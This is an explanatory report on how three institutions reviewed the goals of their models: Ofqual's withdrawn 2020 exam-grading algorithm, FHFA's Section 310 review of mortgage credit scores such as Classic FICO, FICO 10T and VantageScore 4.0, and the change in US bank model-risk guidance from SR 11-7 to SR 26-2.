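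Meadows's evidence was strong. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of pupils reaching a B at A level by 13 percentage points, and the share reaching a 4 at GCSE by 10 points. The increases were largest at those grades. Schools might have focused their GCSE teaching on pupils close to a pass, but she saw no plausible reason for real improvement at A level to cluster at the boundary between B and C. Teachers' generosity also varied by type of school in a way Ofqual did not see in normal years. At A level it averaged 0.51 of a grade at further-education colleges and 0.37 at sixth-form colleges.

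Some teachers had told Ofqual that their schools raised every grade by one. Other schools had checked their proposed grades against past results and lowered them before submitting them. Under Coles's model, pupils at the first kind of school would have gained at the expense of pupils at the second. Ofqual could not solve this by excluding the most generous schools, because generosity varied by degree and there was no clear cutoff.

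Meadows also compared both sets of grades with the National Reference Test, which a sample of pupils sits each year to show whether national performance has changed. The calculated grades matched schools' results on the test better than the teachers' grades did. She acknowledged that combining the two might work even better, but nobody had built Coles's model, so Ofqual could not check. Finally, the exam boards had already begun awarding grades, and building a new model would have delayed the results.

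Ofqual and the department also had two legal objections to Coles's model. Ofqual had not consulted on it, and it would conflict with Ofqual's duty to maintain standards over time. Andrew McCully, a senior official at the department, noted that morning that the case against the model had so far relied on these objections. He wanted evidence that the model was also no fairer, to use in calls to school leaders that day. He had heard that independent schools would be among the main winners and sponsored academies the main losers. The figures Meadows sent an hour later gave this little support at A level, where independent schools and city academies had both been generous by 0.45 of a grade.

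This was a good case against relying more on teachers' grades, especially so late, but a much weaker one against changing the aim. Meadows did not discuss whether a grade that was too low did more harm than one that was too high. The legal duty to maintain standards was not absolute either, because Ofqual had to fulfil it only "so far as reasonably practicable", as Ofqual (2025) explained to the inquiry. Calculated grades already conflicted with Ofqual's objectives, and Coles had proposed amending the remit to deal with this conflict.

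Ofqual could also have been more generous without relying more on teachers' grades. The model's final grade boundaries depended on a national prediction, which Ofqual could in principle have raised by a few points. That would have helped pupils near a boundary whether their schools had graded strictly or generously. In their emails of 20 July, officials discussed only Coles's model. Ofqual's outside experts had discussed greater generosity earlier, but they were advising on how to carry out Williamson's aim and could not change it.

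### From the aim to the outliers

By the end of July, officials were concentrating on a smaller problem, the "outliers". These were high-performing pupils at schools with poor past results, whom the model was likely to mark down. On 31 July, Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs one of the exam boards, told the department that his team had identified between 400 and 4,000 of them, depending on the model. He suggested giving their names to universities or to UCAS, the university admissions service, so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. The department passed this on to Ofqual. According to MacNamara, it was eventually decided to deal with outliers through appeals. She thought this was wrong and that officials could have corrected many of the model's faults before results day.

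Ofqual had already found it hard to design a fair appeal. In May it had considered letting schools that were improving quickly use standardised aptitude tests as evidence, but only about half of schools had the data. It had also seen problems with mock exams, which schools held at different times.

Treating the problem as one of outliers made it look much smaller. Even 4,000 pupils were few compared with the roughly 281,000 A-level grades that the model lowered. Coles was less concerned about outliers than about the far larger number of ordinary pupils who would get a grade too low because their school's results happened to be better than usual that year.

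On 4 August, Ofqual's board discussed the risk that outliers would get unreliable results. The minutes record serious concern, but members accepted that there was no defensible way to correct those results in advance. Schools Week's *DfE knew scale of result downgrades before 2020 exams fiasco* describes emails in which Jacquie Spatcher, a deputy director at the department, asked Ofqual for reassurance about outliers on 5 August. Williamson later told journalists that he had become aware of real concerns about pupils' grades over the weekend after results day. But the emails show that his department had heard serious concerns well before then, and he had heard them himself in meetings in July.

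### Scotland, mock exams and the withdrawal

Scotland published its results on 4 August, the day Ofqual's board met. Its exam body had also adjusted teachers' grades, lowering about 125,000 of them. After a week of protests, John Swinney, the Scottish education secretary, restored the grades that teachers had proposed. Tes reports that critics, including Johann Lamont, a former leader of Scottish Labour, had also warned him of possible problems in the weeks before results day.

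Ofqual believed its model was better than Scotland's. Coles told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that, even if this was true, it was implausible that the public would find Ofqual's model more acceptable, because Scotland's had been more generous. MacNamara called Scotland a dress rehearsal and criticised the government, including its central departments, for not acting on it.

The government responded by adding a ground for appeal. On the evening of 11 August, less than two days before A-level pupils got their results, Williamson announced that they could appeal using a valid mock exam result. Ministers called the combination of calculated grades, mock appeals and autumn exams a "triple lock". Nobody had yet settled what counted as a valid mock. Some schools had held mocks under strict exam conditions, others had marked them harshly to encourage revision, and some pupils had not sat one. Ofqual published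 its criteria on Saturday 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

By then, pupils had their results. Critics objected first to the gains at independent schools, and attention then turned to pupils whose grades had fallen sharply. Tes' *Revealed* (2020), a report on Ofqual's minutes, notes that the board met three times in one day to discuss going back to teachers' grades. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave way and agreed to give pupils the higher of the grade their school had proposed and the calculated grade.

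The delay caused practical problems. UCAS estimated that about 15,000 applicants rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions, according to Bournemouth University's *HE policy update 20th August 2020* (2020). About 100,000 others whose grades rose already had their first choice. The 15,000 had to go back to universities that had spent several days filling places.

Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, told the House of Commons Education Committee on 2 September that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept calculated grades. He said Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams or delaying them, and had suggested some kind of certificate if neither was possible. Williamson had then announced calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further. Taylor was right that the minister had set the aim, but Ofqual's board had chosen to follow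 it. Sally Collier, the Chief Regulator, had resigned before Taylor spoke, while Williamson stayed in office for another year.

### What witnesses told the Covid Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined these decisions at hearings in the autumn of 2025. Coles said that officials had begun by asking how to avoid grade inflation, when they should have asked what would be fairest to young people. Governments had worked for years to stop grades rising, and he thought this aim had become almost a fixed belief. He said that nobody was questioning it as the objective.

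That overstates things slightly, since he had questioned it himself. A week after the withdrawal, MacNamara made the narrower criticism that the department had not tested its bigger aims early on, including the priority it gave to preventing grade inflation. She contrasted this with the government's more generous approach elsewhere, such as its furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work. Ofqual and its experts had considered the drawbacks of steady grades, but there is little sign that the department, which was responsible for the aim, seriously compared it with a more generous one.

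Coles also said that, by Ofqual's own reckoning, only about 60% of calculated grades would have been correct, leaving about 2 million GCSE grades wrong, half too high and half too low. If each of a pupil's ten GCSE grades had an independent 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten were right would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The real share of pupils with ten correct grades would probably have been higher, because a pupil whom the model misjudged in one subject was more likely to be misjudged in others. Exam marking is also imperfect, so a normal year would have produced some wrong grades too. Still, errors on anything like this scale made it very important which mistake was worse.

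Williamson agreed that the model had been wrong and blamed "groupthink" across all four nations of the UK. Asked why people had worried so much about grade inflation in an emergency, he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the concern was almost institutionalised at Ofqual, and that politicians and civil servants had repeated it for so long that they believed it. He also pointed out that teaching unions, head teachers and the Labour Party had all supported some adjustment of teachers' grades. He thought Collier and the whole board would have resigned or resisted if he had ordered Ofqual to drop its model.

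His evidence also shows that all his professional advice on assessment came from the regulator, Ofqual, which kept telling him that its system was the best available. MacNamara doubted whether the department understood the algorithm. The minister could change the aim, but his advice on whether it was working came from the organisation that had built a model to meet it. Ofqual did not regard public anger as a reason to lower standards. It told the inquiry that when maintaining standards leads to results that people dislike, its role is to explain those results and why standards matter.

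Susan Acland-Hood, the department's most senior official by 2025, defended the original aim of maintaining standards as a matter of fairness. "Fairness matters between years as well as within years," she said, in evidence that Tes reported. Oldroyd adds that the department feared for the 2020 pupils, because people might come to distrust their whole year group's grades.

This is a serious defence, and Coles had never denied that standards mattered. He wanted to give up some fairness between years to treat that year's pupils less harshly. Acland-Hood's point explains why there had to be a limit on how generous grades could be, but it does not show that the limit should have been close to zero.

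A compromise might not have survived results day. Acland-Hood and Williamson came to think that the public would have rejected any adjustment to teachers' grades. Scotland's experience supports them, since its more generous model collapsed within a week. But Coles was arguing mainly about which system would be fairest, and a fairer system might still have been unpopular. He was also dissatisfied with the final grades. He thought that checking and guiding schools' grading earlier would have prevented some of the most inflated results, particularly at independent colleges.

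The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has not yet published its findings on children and young people. After the hearings, its *October Newsletter* (2025) said that the chair, Baroness Hallett, would consider the evidence before making recommendations. The inquiry's most recent report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026 and covers a different subject.

### How the grading standard changed after 2020

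In January 2021 the government cancelled exams again, and Williamson told Parliament that he would trust teachers rather than algorithms. After a joint consultation that drew more than 100,000 responses, the department and Ofqual decided that teachers would base grades on pupils' actual work and assess pupils only on what they had been taught. No formula would force the results to match earlier years, so Williamson had given up the aim of a steady distribution months before anyone received a grade.

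Results rose further than they had in 2020. On 30 September 2021, with exams due to return, Ofqual announced that it would aim for a midpoint between the 2019 and 2021 results in 2022, and that it expected to return to the pre-pandemic standard in 2023.

| Year | How A-level pupils in England got their grades | Aim for national results | Grades at A or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | Similar to earlier years | 25.2% |
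| 2020, withdrawn | Statistical model | Similar to earlier years | 27.6% |
| 2020, final | Higher of the school's grade and the model's | None | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessment of pupils' work | No fixed distribution | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams | Midway between 2019 and 2021 | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams | Return to the pre-pandemic standard | 26.5% |

The exact midpoint for 2022 would have been 34.75%, so Ofqual came close. For 2023 it also told exam boards to allow for slightly weaker work, so that pupils whose schooling was disrupted by the pandemic would not get lower grades than similar pupils before the pandemic.

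The change put the pupils of 2023 at a disadvantage. The share of grades at A or above fell by almost 18 percentage points between 2021 and 2023, so an applicant from 2023 could look weaker than an equally able one from 2021. This was the unfairness between years that Acland-Hood had in mind. But Ofqual had published its timetable almost two years before the 2023 results, which gave universities time to adjust their offers and schools time to warn their pupils.

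## US mortgage credit scores and the law that forced a review

Ofqual had to settle on a grading standard every summer because a new year group was waiting for results, but credit scores have no such deadline. One set of scores had no competitor in US mortgage lending from the late 1990s until 2026, even though Congress passed a law in 2018 that made the two companies at the centre of the market test alternatives.

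Those companies are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They buy home loans from lenders, guarantee them and package them into securities for investors. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates both companies and has controlled them since 2008 through a conservatorship. Fannie and Freddie buy most conventional mortgages, so their credit-score rules effectively become the industry's, according to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender*.

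### What a credit score predicts

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to keep up their payments. Developers build the scores from the records of three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The scores mortgage lenders use run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means lower risk.

The target variable is default. FHFA's *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models* (2019), the rule that implemented the 2018 law, gives the generally accepted definition as a payment 90 days late within two years. A company that buys 30-year loans cares more broadly about whether borrowers will repay and how much it will lose if they don't. The definition includes a borrower who falls 90 days behind in month 18 and then catches up, but not one who pays on time for two years and stops for good in month 30.

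FICO (2018), the company that developed the dominant score, told FHFA that it had supplied Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 1995. By April 2026 the two had required a version called Classic FICO for nearly 30 years, according to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026). Classic FICO consists of three older models, one for each credit bureau. A lender normally takes the middle of a borrower's three scores. If several people borrow together, the loan's score is the lowest of their middle scores. For example, if one borrower has scores of 690, 705 and 722, and the other's middle score is 668, the lender compares 705 with 668 and uses 668.

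FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) describes several ways Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use credit scores. They set minimum scores for some types of loan, vary their upfront fees partly by score, and pass the scores on to investors. But both also have automated underwriting systems that weigh a borrower's income, assets, debts and down payment. Freddie Mac's system includes the score in its assessment of risk. Fannie Mae's applies a minimum score, then assesses risk from the credit report itself.

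### What had changed around Classic FICO

Newer models use information that Classic FICO leaves out, such as trended data, a record of balances, credit limits and payments going back up to 24 months. Suppose two people each owe $3,000 on a credit card. One has paid the debt down from $6,000, while the other owed nothing a year ago. Trended data shows this difference, but their current balances don't. The newer models also use rent payments that appear in a credit file.

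Developers had also changed how they treated the kinds of information they already used. They rebuilt their models with data from after the financial crisis, gave medical debts less weight, and stopped counting debts in collections that the borrower had paid off.

These changes mattered less for mortgages than they might seem to. Landlords often do not report rent to the bureaus, so few borrowers could benefit from having it counted. The underwriting systems at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also already consider trended data and rent when available, so some of the new information could affect whether a borrower qualified, even though it could not affect the score or the fees based on it.

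### The review that the law replaced

FHFA and the two companies started reviewing the score requirement in 2014. Each company compared Classic FICO with two newer models, FICO 9 and VantageScore 3.0. The three credit bureaus jointly own VantageScore, a rival of FICO. The companies measured each model's accuracy on loans they had bought, and used loan applications to count how many people each model could score. They also ran simulations to see whether their underwriting systems would accept more loans with the newer scores.

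FHFA concluded from the results that switching offered "only marginal benefits." The companies' own underwriting systems predicted defaults more precisely than any of the three scores alone. FHFA still thought an update was desirable, partly because it would treat medical and paid-off debts more fairly, and planned to choose a replacement in 2018.

Congress then passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, and Section 310 set conditions for any credit score that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac required. In July 2018 FHFA stopped its own review so that it could work on those conditions. That review had been close to a decision, and the more formal one that replaced it took four more years. By FHFA's estimates, a decision in 2018 could have put FICO 9 or VantageScore 3.0 into use at the two companies in 2020 or 2021. Borrowers with medical debts might have gained from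 that, but the improvement in accuracy would have been slight. The new process was open to any developer and brought in later models that FHFA had not been considering.

### Section 310 and the four phases

Section 310 does not require Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to use a credit score, but if either company makes a score a condition of buying a loan, it must first validate and approve the scoring model. It has to consider the model's accuracy, reliability and integrity, its record of predicting defaults and other credit behaviour, and whether using it is consistent with running the company safely.

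The 2019 rule divides this work into four phases. In the first, the companies publish an invitation to developers after FHFA approves it. In the second, developers apply, certify that their models meet fair-lending requirements, and show that lenders already use their scores.

The third phase tests each model on its own. To be accurate, a model must rank borrowers correctly by their risk of default. To be reliable, it must stay accurate at different points in the economic cycle. To have integrity, it must use relevant data that reasonably cover a borrower's credit history and finances, and FHFA acknowledged that judging this was subjective.

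In the fourth phase, each company assesses how adopting the model would affect its own systems, fair lending, access to credit, competition between score developers, and costs to the rest of the industry. It then proposes a decision, which FHFA approves or rejects.

The rule allows up to 240 days for the third phase, 240 for the fourth and 45 for FHFA's decision, a total of 525, though FHFA can extend its own part. In the first round, applications closed on 15 September 2020 and FHFA announced the new models 769 days later, on 24 October 2022. Waiting for the credit bureaus' data may explain some of the difference, because testing could not start until an application was complete.

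Only FHFA can open a new round. Anyone may ask for one, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cannot approve a model outside a round. FHFA originally proposed a round at least every seven years unless it decided otherwise. Some commenters thought seven years was too long for a quickly changing field, while others worried about the cost of frequent changes. In response, FHFA dropped the cycle and chose to decide the timing itself. This let it act sooner but also removed the only date that would have prompted a review. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency's history of the process, lists one invitation, from February 2020. Under the proposed cycle, another would have been due by early 2027.

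### How accurate the new models are

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Joint Enterprise Credit Score Solicitation* (2020) set out the tests for the first round. The companies used loans they had bought from March 2009 to February 2010, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, and from July 2016 to June 2017. They checked which borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months of the loan's purchase.

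To measure accuracy, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS. For any cutoff score s, let B(s) be the share of defaulting borrowers who score below s, and G(s) the share of other borrowers who do. Then

KS = the largest value of B(s) − G(s) over all cutoffs.

Suppose 55% of defaulters score below 680 but only 20% of other borrowers do. If no other cutoff separates the two groups better, KS is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. KS is 0 if a score doesn't separate the groups at all and 1 if it separates them perfectly. The companies set the pass mark at 0.35 after looking at how Classic FICO performed on the 2016–17 loans.

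The developers paid for much of this work. Each owed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac an upfront fee of $200,000, and Fannie Mae expected to charge up to $450,000 more. But the two companies chose the loans and ran the tests, so the developers had little chance to pick favorable evidence.

Classic FICO passed in November 2020. In October 2022 FHFA announced that two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, had also passed. FHFA describes them as more predictive of default than Classic FICO, but its account gives no figure for the difference.

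Some of that difference may come from how lenders chose the loans. Several people who commented on the 2019 rule warned of a known bias that makes new scores look more accurate than old ones when they are not. Selection is a likely cause, and an invented example with 400 applicants and two equally good scores shows how.

| Old score | New score | Applicants | Share who would default |
|---|---|---|---|
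| High | High | 100 | 2% |
| High | Low | 100 | 6% |
| Low | High | 100 | 6% |
| Low | Low | 100 | 10% |

Among all 400 people, 4% of those with high scores and 8% of those with low scores default under each model. Suppose lenders approve only the 200 people with high old scores. Everyone in this sample has the same old score, so it cannot separate good loans from bad. The new score still separates a group with 2% defaults from one with 6%, so it looks much better. The actual bias would be milder because real lenders approve some people with low scores. However, every loan in the companies' tests came from a market that used Classic FICO.

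The older loans also call for caution because, as FHFA later noted, reliable trended data from all three bureaus begin only in April 2013. The 2009–10 loans were meant to show how the models held up in a bad economy, but they probably provide little evidence of how well trended data would do in one.

### How many more people get a score

FICO 9 and Classic FICO can score people only if they have an account at least six months old and one that a lender has reported to a bureau in the past six months. FHFA found that VantageScore 3.0 had looser requirements. It could score someone who had held a first credit card for three months, or someone who had no accounts but owed a debt to a collection agency.

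VantageScore claims that its 4.0 model makes it possible to score 33 million more US adults, according to Money Talks News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027*. The company has an interest in reporting a large number. Many of those adults may not want a mortgage or be able to afford one, and some may score too low to get one. Fannie Mae's underwriting system has also been able to assess people without a credit score since 2016, and Freddie Mac's since 2017. The number of people who can get a mortgage only because of the new model must therefore be much smaller than 33 million, but the model could matter a great deal to someone whose lender turns away anyone without a score.

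VantageScore also says independent studies found its model the most predictive in the US mortgage market, and that adopting it could save lenders and consumers up to $1 billion in the first year. FICO sells both Classic FICO and 10T, so its claims about either need the same caution.

On this evidence, Classic FICO's age did not make it a bad model. FHFA still considered it a reasonable predictor of default in 2017, and the model passed the companies' tests in 2020. Its main faults affected particular groups of people. A borrower with an old medical debt might pay a higher fee because the model misjudged that debt, even if correcting the mistake barely changed the model's accuracy across millions of loans.

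### Why approval did not mean use

FHFA expected the industry to need up to 24 months to switch once a new model was approved. It took almost four years before all lenders could use one, and the plan changed during that time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | FHFA approves both new models and plans to require both scores on every loan where available |
| January 2025 | FHFA postpones the change, due in late 2025, without setting a new date |
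| July 2025 | FHFA decides to let lenders use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for the time being |
| April 2026 | A limited group of lenders gains access to VantageScore 4.0 |
| July 2026 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac publish FICO 10T scores for past loans |
| September 2026 | All approved lenders may use VantageScore 4.0 |

Switching is expensive because many organisations build the score into their own calculations. A 620 from one model does not indicate the same risk as a 620 from another, and no fixed adjustment can convert one score into the other, because the models rank people differently. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac therefore have to revise their fees. Mortgage insurers have to recalculate their premiums and file them with each state's regulator. Lenders need new software, and banks must also follow their regulators' guidance on models. FHFA called the decisions about whether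 and how to update the scores "among the most difficult we have faced".

Investors also need time, because they use credit scores to estimate how many borrowers will default and how many will repay early. They often agree to buy mortgage securities before knowing which loans the securities will contain, which works only if the loans are similar enough to be interchangeable. FHFA worried that mixing two kinds of score could make the securities harder to trade.

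In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans to help investors compare the models. They published the equivalent data for FICO 10T two years later. They did not agree on terms with FICO for publishing that data until December 2025, more than three years after FHFA approved the model.

Vendors also took years to change their systems. Informative Research, which supplies credit data to lenders, started work in 2023 and finished its part for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in August 2026 (Informative Research, 2026).

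These costs were real, but the original plan added to them by requiring two new scores at once. After FHFA decided to offer just one new score as an option, the first lenders gained access within ten months, though years of earlier preparation also helped. The delay benefited FICO, which earns a royalty on each of its scores that a bureau sells and faced no competition on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until April 2026.

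About 50 lenders took part in the limited rollout. According to VantageScore, as reported in Inman's *NAR praises FHFA move on VantageScore 4.0 credit scoring* (2026), lenders used its score for about 9% of the mortgages the two companies securitised between May and August. On 3 September, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, ordered the companies to open the rollout to all lenders. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that 37% of that month's applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0 score. Lenders can also request a FICO score, so they may not have relied on VantageScore for all of these applications.

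The transition is incomplete. Lenders must use Classic FICO when a person rather than an automated system assesses the loan, and FHFA has not said when it will retire the model. Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac has a start date for FICO 10T.

### Letting lenders choose

The temporary policy carries a risk that FHFA identified in 2017. If lenders could choose between two scores, they might submit the higher one, and the companies would then charge too little for the risk. To prevent this, FHFA proposed requiring each lender to use one model for a fixed period, such as a year. The current policy lets lenders choose a model for each loan.

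Suppose a borrower's risk corresponds to a score of 700, and each model independently gives either 680 or 720 with equal probability. Each model's average is 700. The higher of the two scores is 720 in three cases out of four, so its average is

0.75 × 720 + 0.25 × 680 = 710.

Choosing the higher score every time would therefore make borrowers look 10 points safer than they are, even though neither model is biased.

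Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had separate fees for each scoring model during the limited rollout, then aligned the fees at the end of September 2026. The change simplifies the system but also gives lenders a reason to compare the two scores before choosing one. FHFA has promised safeguards "as appropriate", and the companies have begun disclosing VantageScore 4.0 scores to investors alongside the older ones, which should make any pattern in those choices easier to spot.

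The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a separate agency that insures mortgages, will accept both new models from January 2027, but with a stricter rule. Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026) explains that if a lender submits scores from several models, the lowest counts. In the example above, the average would fall to 690. Lenders can avoid this by submitting only one model's scores, so the rule only partly fixes the problem.

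### Whether anyone reviewed the objective

Besides accuracy, FHFA and the two companies considered access to credit and competition, which the fourth phase covered. Officials' priorities also shifted. In 2017 FHFA wrote that its aim was "not to help any particular company sell more credit scores", but by April 2026 its *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* presented competition and lower costs as main reasons for the change. These priorities affected which scores lenders could buy, but not what the scores predicted.

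FHFA briefly reconsidered the target variable. While drafting the 2019 rule, it asked for comments on other definitions of default, and one commenter suggested a longer window because mortgages last a long time. FHFA kept the two-year window because it was the industry standard and matched how the companies used scores. It also noted that after two years, a score from the time of application becomes less predictive, while the borrower's payment history and home equity become more predictive. FHFA encouraged the companies to test longer windows as well, but the standard they published in 2020 still used a 24-month window.

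Those are sensible reasons for comparing scores over two years, but they don't show that later defaults matter less to the owner of a 30-year loan. The industry also didn't develop its standard mainly for mortgages. According to an Experian report that FHFA cited, mortgages accounted for only 3–5% of the use of credit scores in lending.

The rule also makes the target hard to change. It requires the companies to test models against the industry's definition of default, and in future rounds a new model must predict that outcome more accurately than the one already in use. A model built to predict losses over ten years might be much better at identifying the loans that eventually cost Fannie Mae money, but it would fail in the third phase if it were slightly worse at predicting missed payments in the first two years. The companies can add their own tests, but they cannot drop this one unless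 FHFA changes the rule.

FHFA declined to consider some broader questions. One commenter wanted to abolish fees based on credit scores, arguing that they could reduce access to credit for people with low scores, who are disproportionately likely to have low or moderate incomes or belong to minorities. FHFA said that pricing was outside the scope of the rule, and so was requiring data from outside the three bureaus.

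The process was therefore mainly a search for a model that better predicted the same outcome. It went beyond monitoring performance, because the companies compared rival models and considered their wider effects. But although FHFA spent years deciding which model to use, the rule discusses what the model should predict only in a short passage.

The rule also allowed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to stop requiring credit scores from outside developers altogether. Their own underwriting systems already predict defaults better than these scores do. But investors and mortgage insurers still use the scores to set prices, and without them would need another way to compare loans.

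## US bank guidance on reviewing models, 2011 to 2026

Section 310 governs only the credit scores that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require. Banks build or buy many other models to approve loans, set prices and decide how much capital to hold. From 2011, US regulators expected banks to review each of these models at least once a year.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out their expectations in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017 with technical changes. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that gives no interval for reviews.

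### How SR 11-7 worked

The regulators were concerned that a model might contain errors, or that people might use a sound model in situations it did not suit. Such misuse could be accidental, since a bank might keep relying on a model after its customers or markets had changed.

A bank that followed the FDIC's 2017 version of *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* might have wanted a model to help decide who should get a personal loan. Its developers would have started with a clear statement of purpose, such as estimating the chance that an applicant will fall 90 days behind within two years. They would have documented their methods and compared them with alternatives. They would also have had to identify and justify any proxies in their data. The regulators probably meant substitute data, but a strict validator could have asked the developers to justify the 90-day target too.

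The next step was independent validation, in which people who had not built the model and had no stake in the result would check its design, data and assumptions. Developers could do some of this work if someone independent reviewed it critically. If the validators found serious faults, the bank was supposed to fix them before using the model, tightly restrict its use, or reject it.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which meant criticism from informed, objective people who could get a model changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on a quick launch, and no influence if managers can ignore them. The regulators warned that a model's users seldom question a result that benefits them, and may not press for a change that looks expensive.

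Once the model was running, the bank would compare its predictions with what actually happened, which the regulators called outcomes analysis. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans and the model predicts that 4% of them, or 400, will default. If each default were independent of the others, the standard deviation would be

√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20.

About 95% of the time, the bank would then see between 360 and 440 defaults. If it saw 500, well outside that range, it should find out why. Real defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so a sensible range would be wider. A two-year outcome also takes two years to observe, so the regulators asked for early-warning measures that start soon after launch.

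Ongoing monitoring covered changes in products, customers and markets, as well as overrides, cases where staff reject a model's answer. If loan officers often overruled the model and their decisions turned out better, the model probably needed revising.

Each model had an owner accountable for its use and performance. The bank also kept an inventory that listed each model's purpose, its planned validation dates and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. That last entry was close to an expiry date, but the regulators did not explain what should happen once that time had passed.

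### A yearly review was not a yearly validation

SR 11-7 called for a periodic review of each model, "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The reviewer had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the bank was doing enough to validate it, and could simply conclude that the previous validation still held. The regulators thought it generally good practice to repeat full validation, a separate and much larger job, at "some fixed interval", but did not specify one.

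The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (6 October 2025) acknowledged that some small banks had fully validated their models every year whether or not their risks justified it. Others had set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's product failed. The OCC told community banks, those with up to $30 billion in assets, that they did not have to validate models annually. It also promised not to criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validation, provided the bank had made a reasonable choice.

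The yearly review was therefore a real but limited review trigger. A reviewer who asks whether a model is "working as intended" takes the intention as given. A full validation went further. It covered the model's assumptions and choice of variables, so it could have exposed a poor proxy. Neither the review nor the validation required anyone to ask whether the bank should still pursue the goal the model served.

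### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in 2017 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general, including some that rely on judgement | Complex methods only; excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI |
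| Purpose | Start with a clear statement of purpose | Start with a clear statement of purpose |
| Proxies in the data | Identify, justify and document them | No specific advice |
| Frequency of review | At least yearly for each model | Varies with the model |
| Independence | Validators generally separate from developers and users | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Overrides | Record them and analyse the results | No specific advice |
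| Vendor models | Obtain evidence, monitor results and plan for losing the product | Understand the model and check that it stays accurate, reliable and fit for purpose |
| Departing from the guidance | Regulators referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

Generative AI produces material such as text, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, including most that predict default. The exclusion of fixed rules may matter for lending. Refusing everyone with a score below 620 is arguably a fixed rule, even though the score comes from a model, and the choice of 620 determines who gets a loan.

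The agencies also gave banks a way to decide which models need attention. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much it affects the bank's business. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it has become material.

This is a sensible way to protect a bank, but it can give low priority to a model that matters a great deal to customers. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has made 20,000 loans of $2,000 each. The loans total $40 million, or 0.08% of its assets. On size alone, the bank could reasonably call its model for these loans immaterial, although it has used the model to approve 20,000 people's applications and probably to turn down many more.

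The law firm Orrick considers the reduced emphasis on independence a notable shift (*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). SR 11-7 covered reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its staff. The agencies still want challengers to have the standing to bring about change, but let each bank decide how to give them that standing.

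In SR 26-2, the agencies also write that people who use a model's output benefit from "periodically reviewing relevance", a phrase that SR 11-7 lacked. This comes closer to reviewing the model's objective than the old yearly check did, but the agencies mention it only in a list of helpful habits. They set no schedule for it and assign it to the users, whom SR 11-7 had described as unreliable critics.

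The check that vendor models "remain fit for purpose" is more definite because the agencies include it in their account of sound practice, but the bank still defines the purpose. A bank that bought a model to predict missed payments could satisfy the check by confirming that the model still predicts them.

### The regulators' reasons and the critics' replies

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The agency argues that a practice that works at one bank may be wrong for another with different risks. The 2025 bulletin gives this argument some support. A small bank that revalidates a simple, stable model every year has less time for one that is riskier or changing faster.

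Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the new guidance. He said the old text predated generative AI, created a great deal of uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026).

Critics thought the agencies had removed too much. On the Compliance Podcast Network's *Banking Regulators Cut Model Risk Guidance*, Tom Fox and Matt Kelly compared 109 pages of earlier OCC guidance with the new 12. They argued that the agencies now describe good governance in the abstract and leave management to decide what is material and how much oversight it needs. The page count overstates the change to SR 11-7, which was only 18 pages in the FDIC's version. The OCC also withdrew a handbook booklet on model risk that it had added. The point about management is stronger, because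 the managers who decide that a model is immaterial may be the ones who would have to pay for reviewing it.

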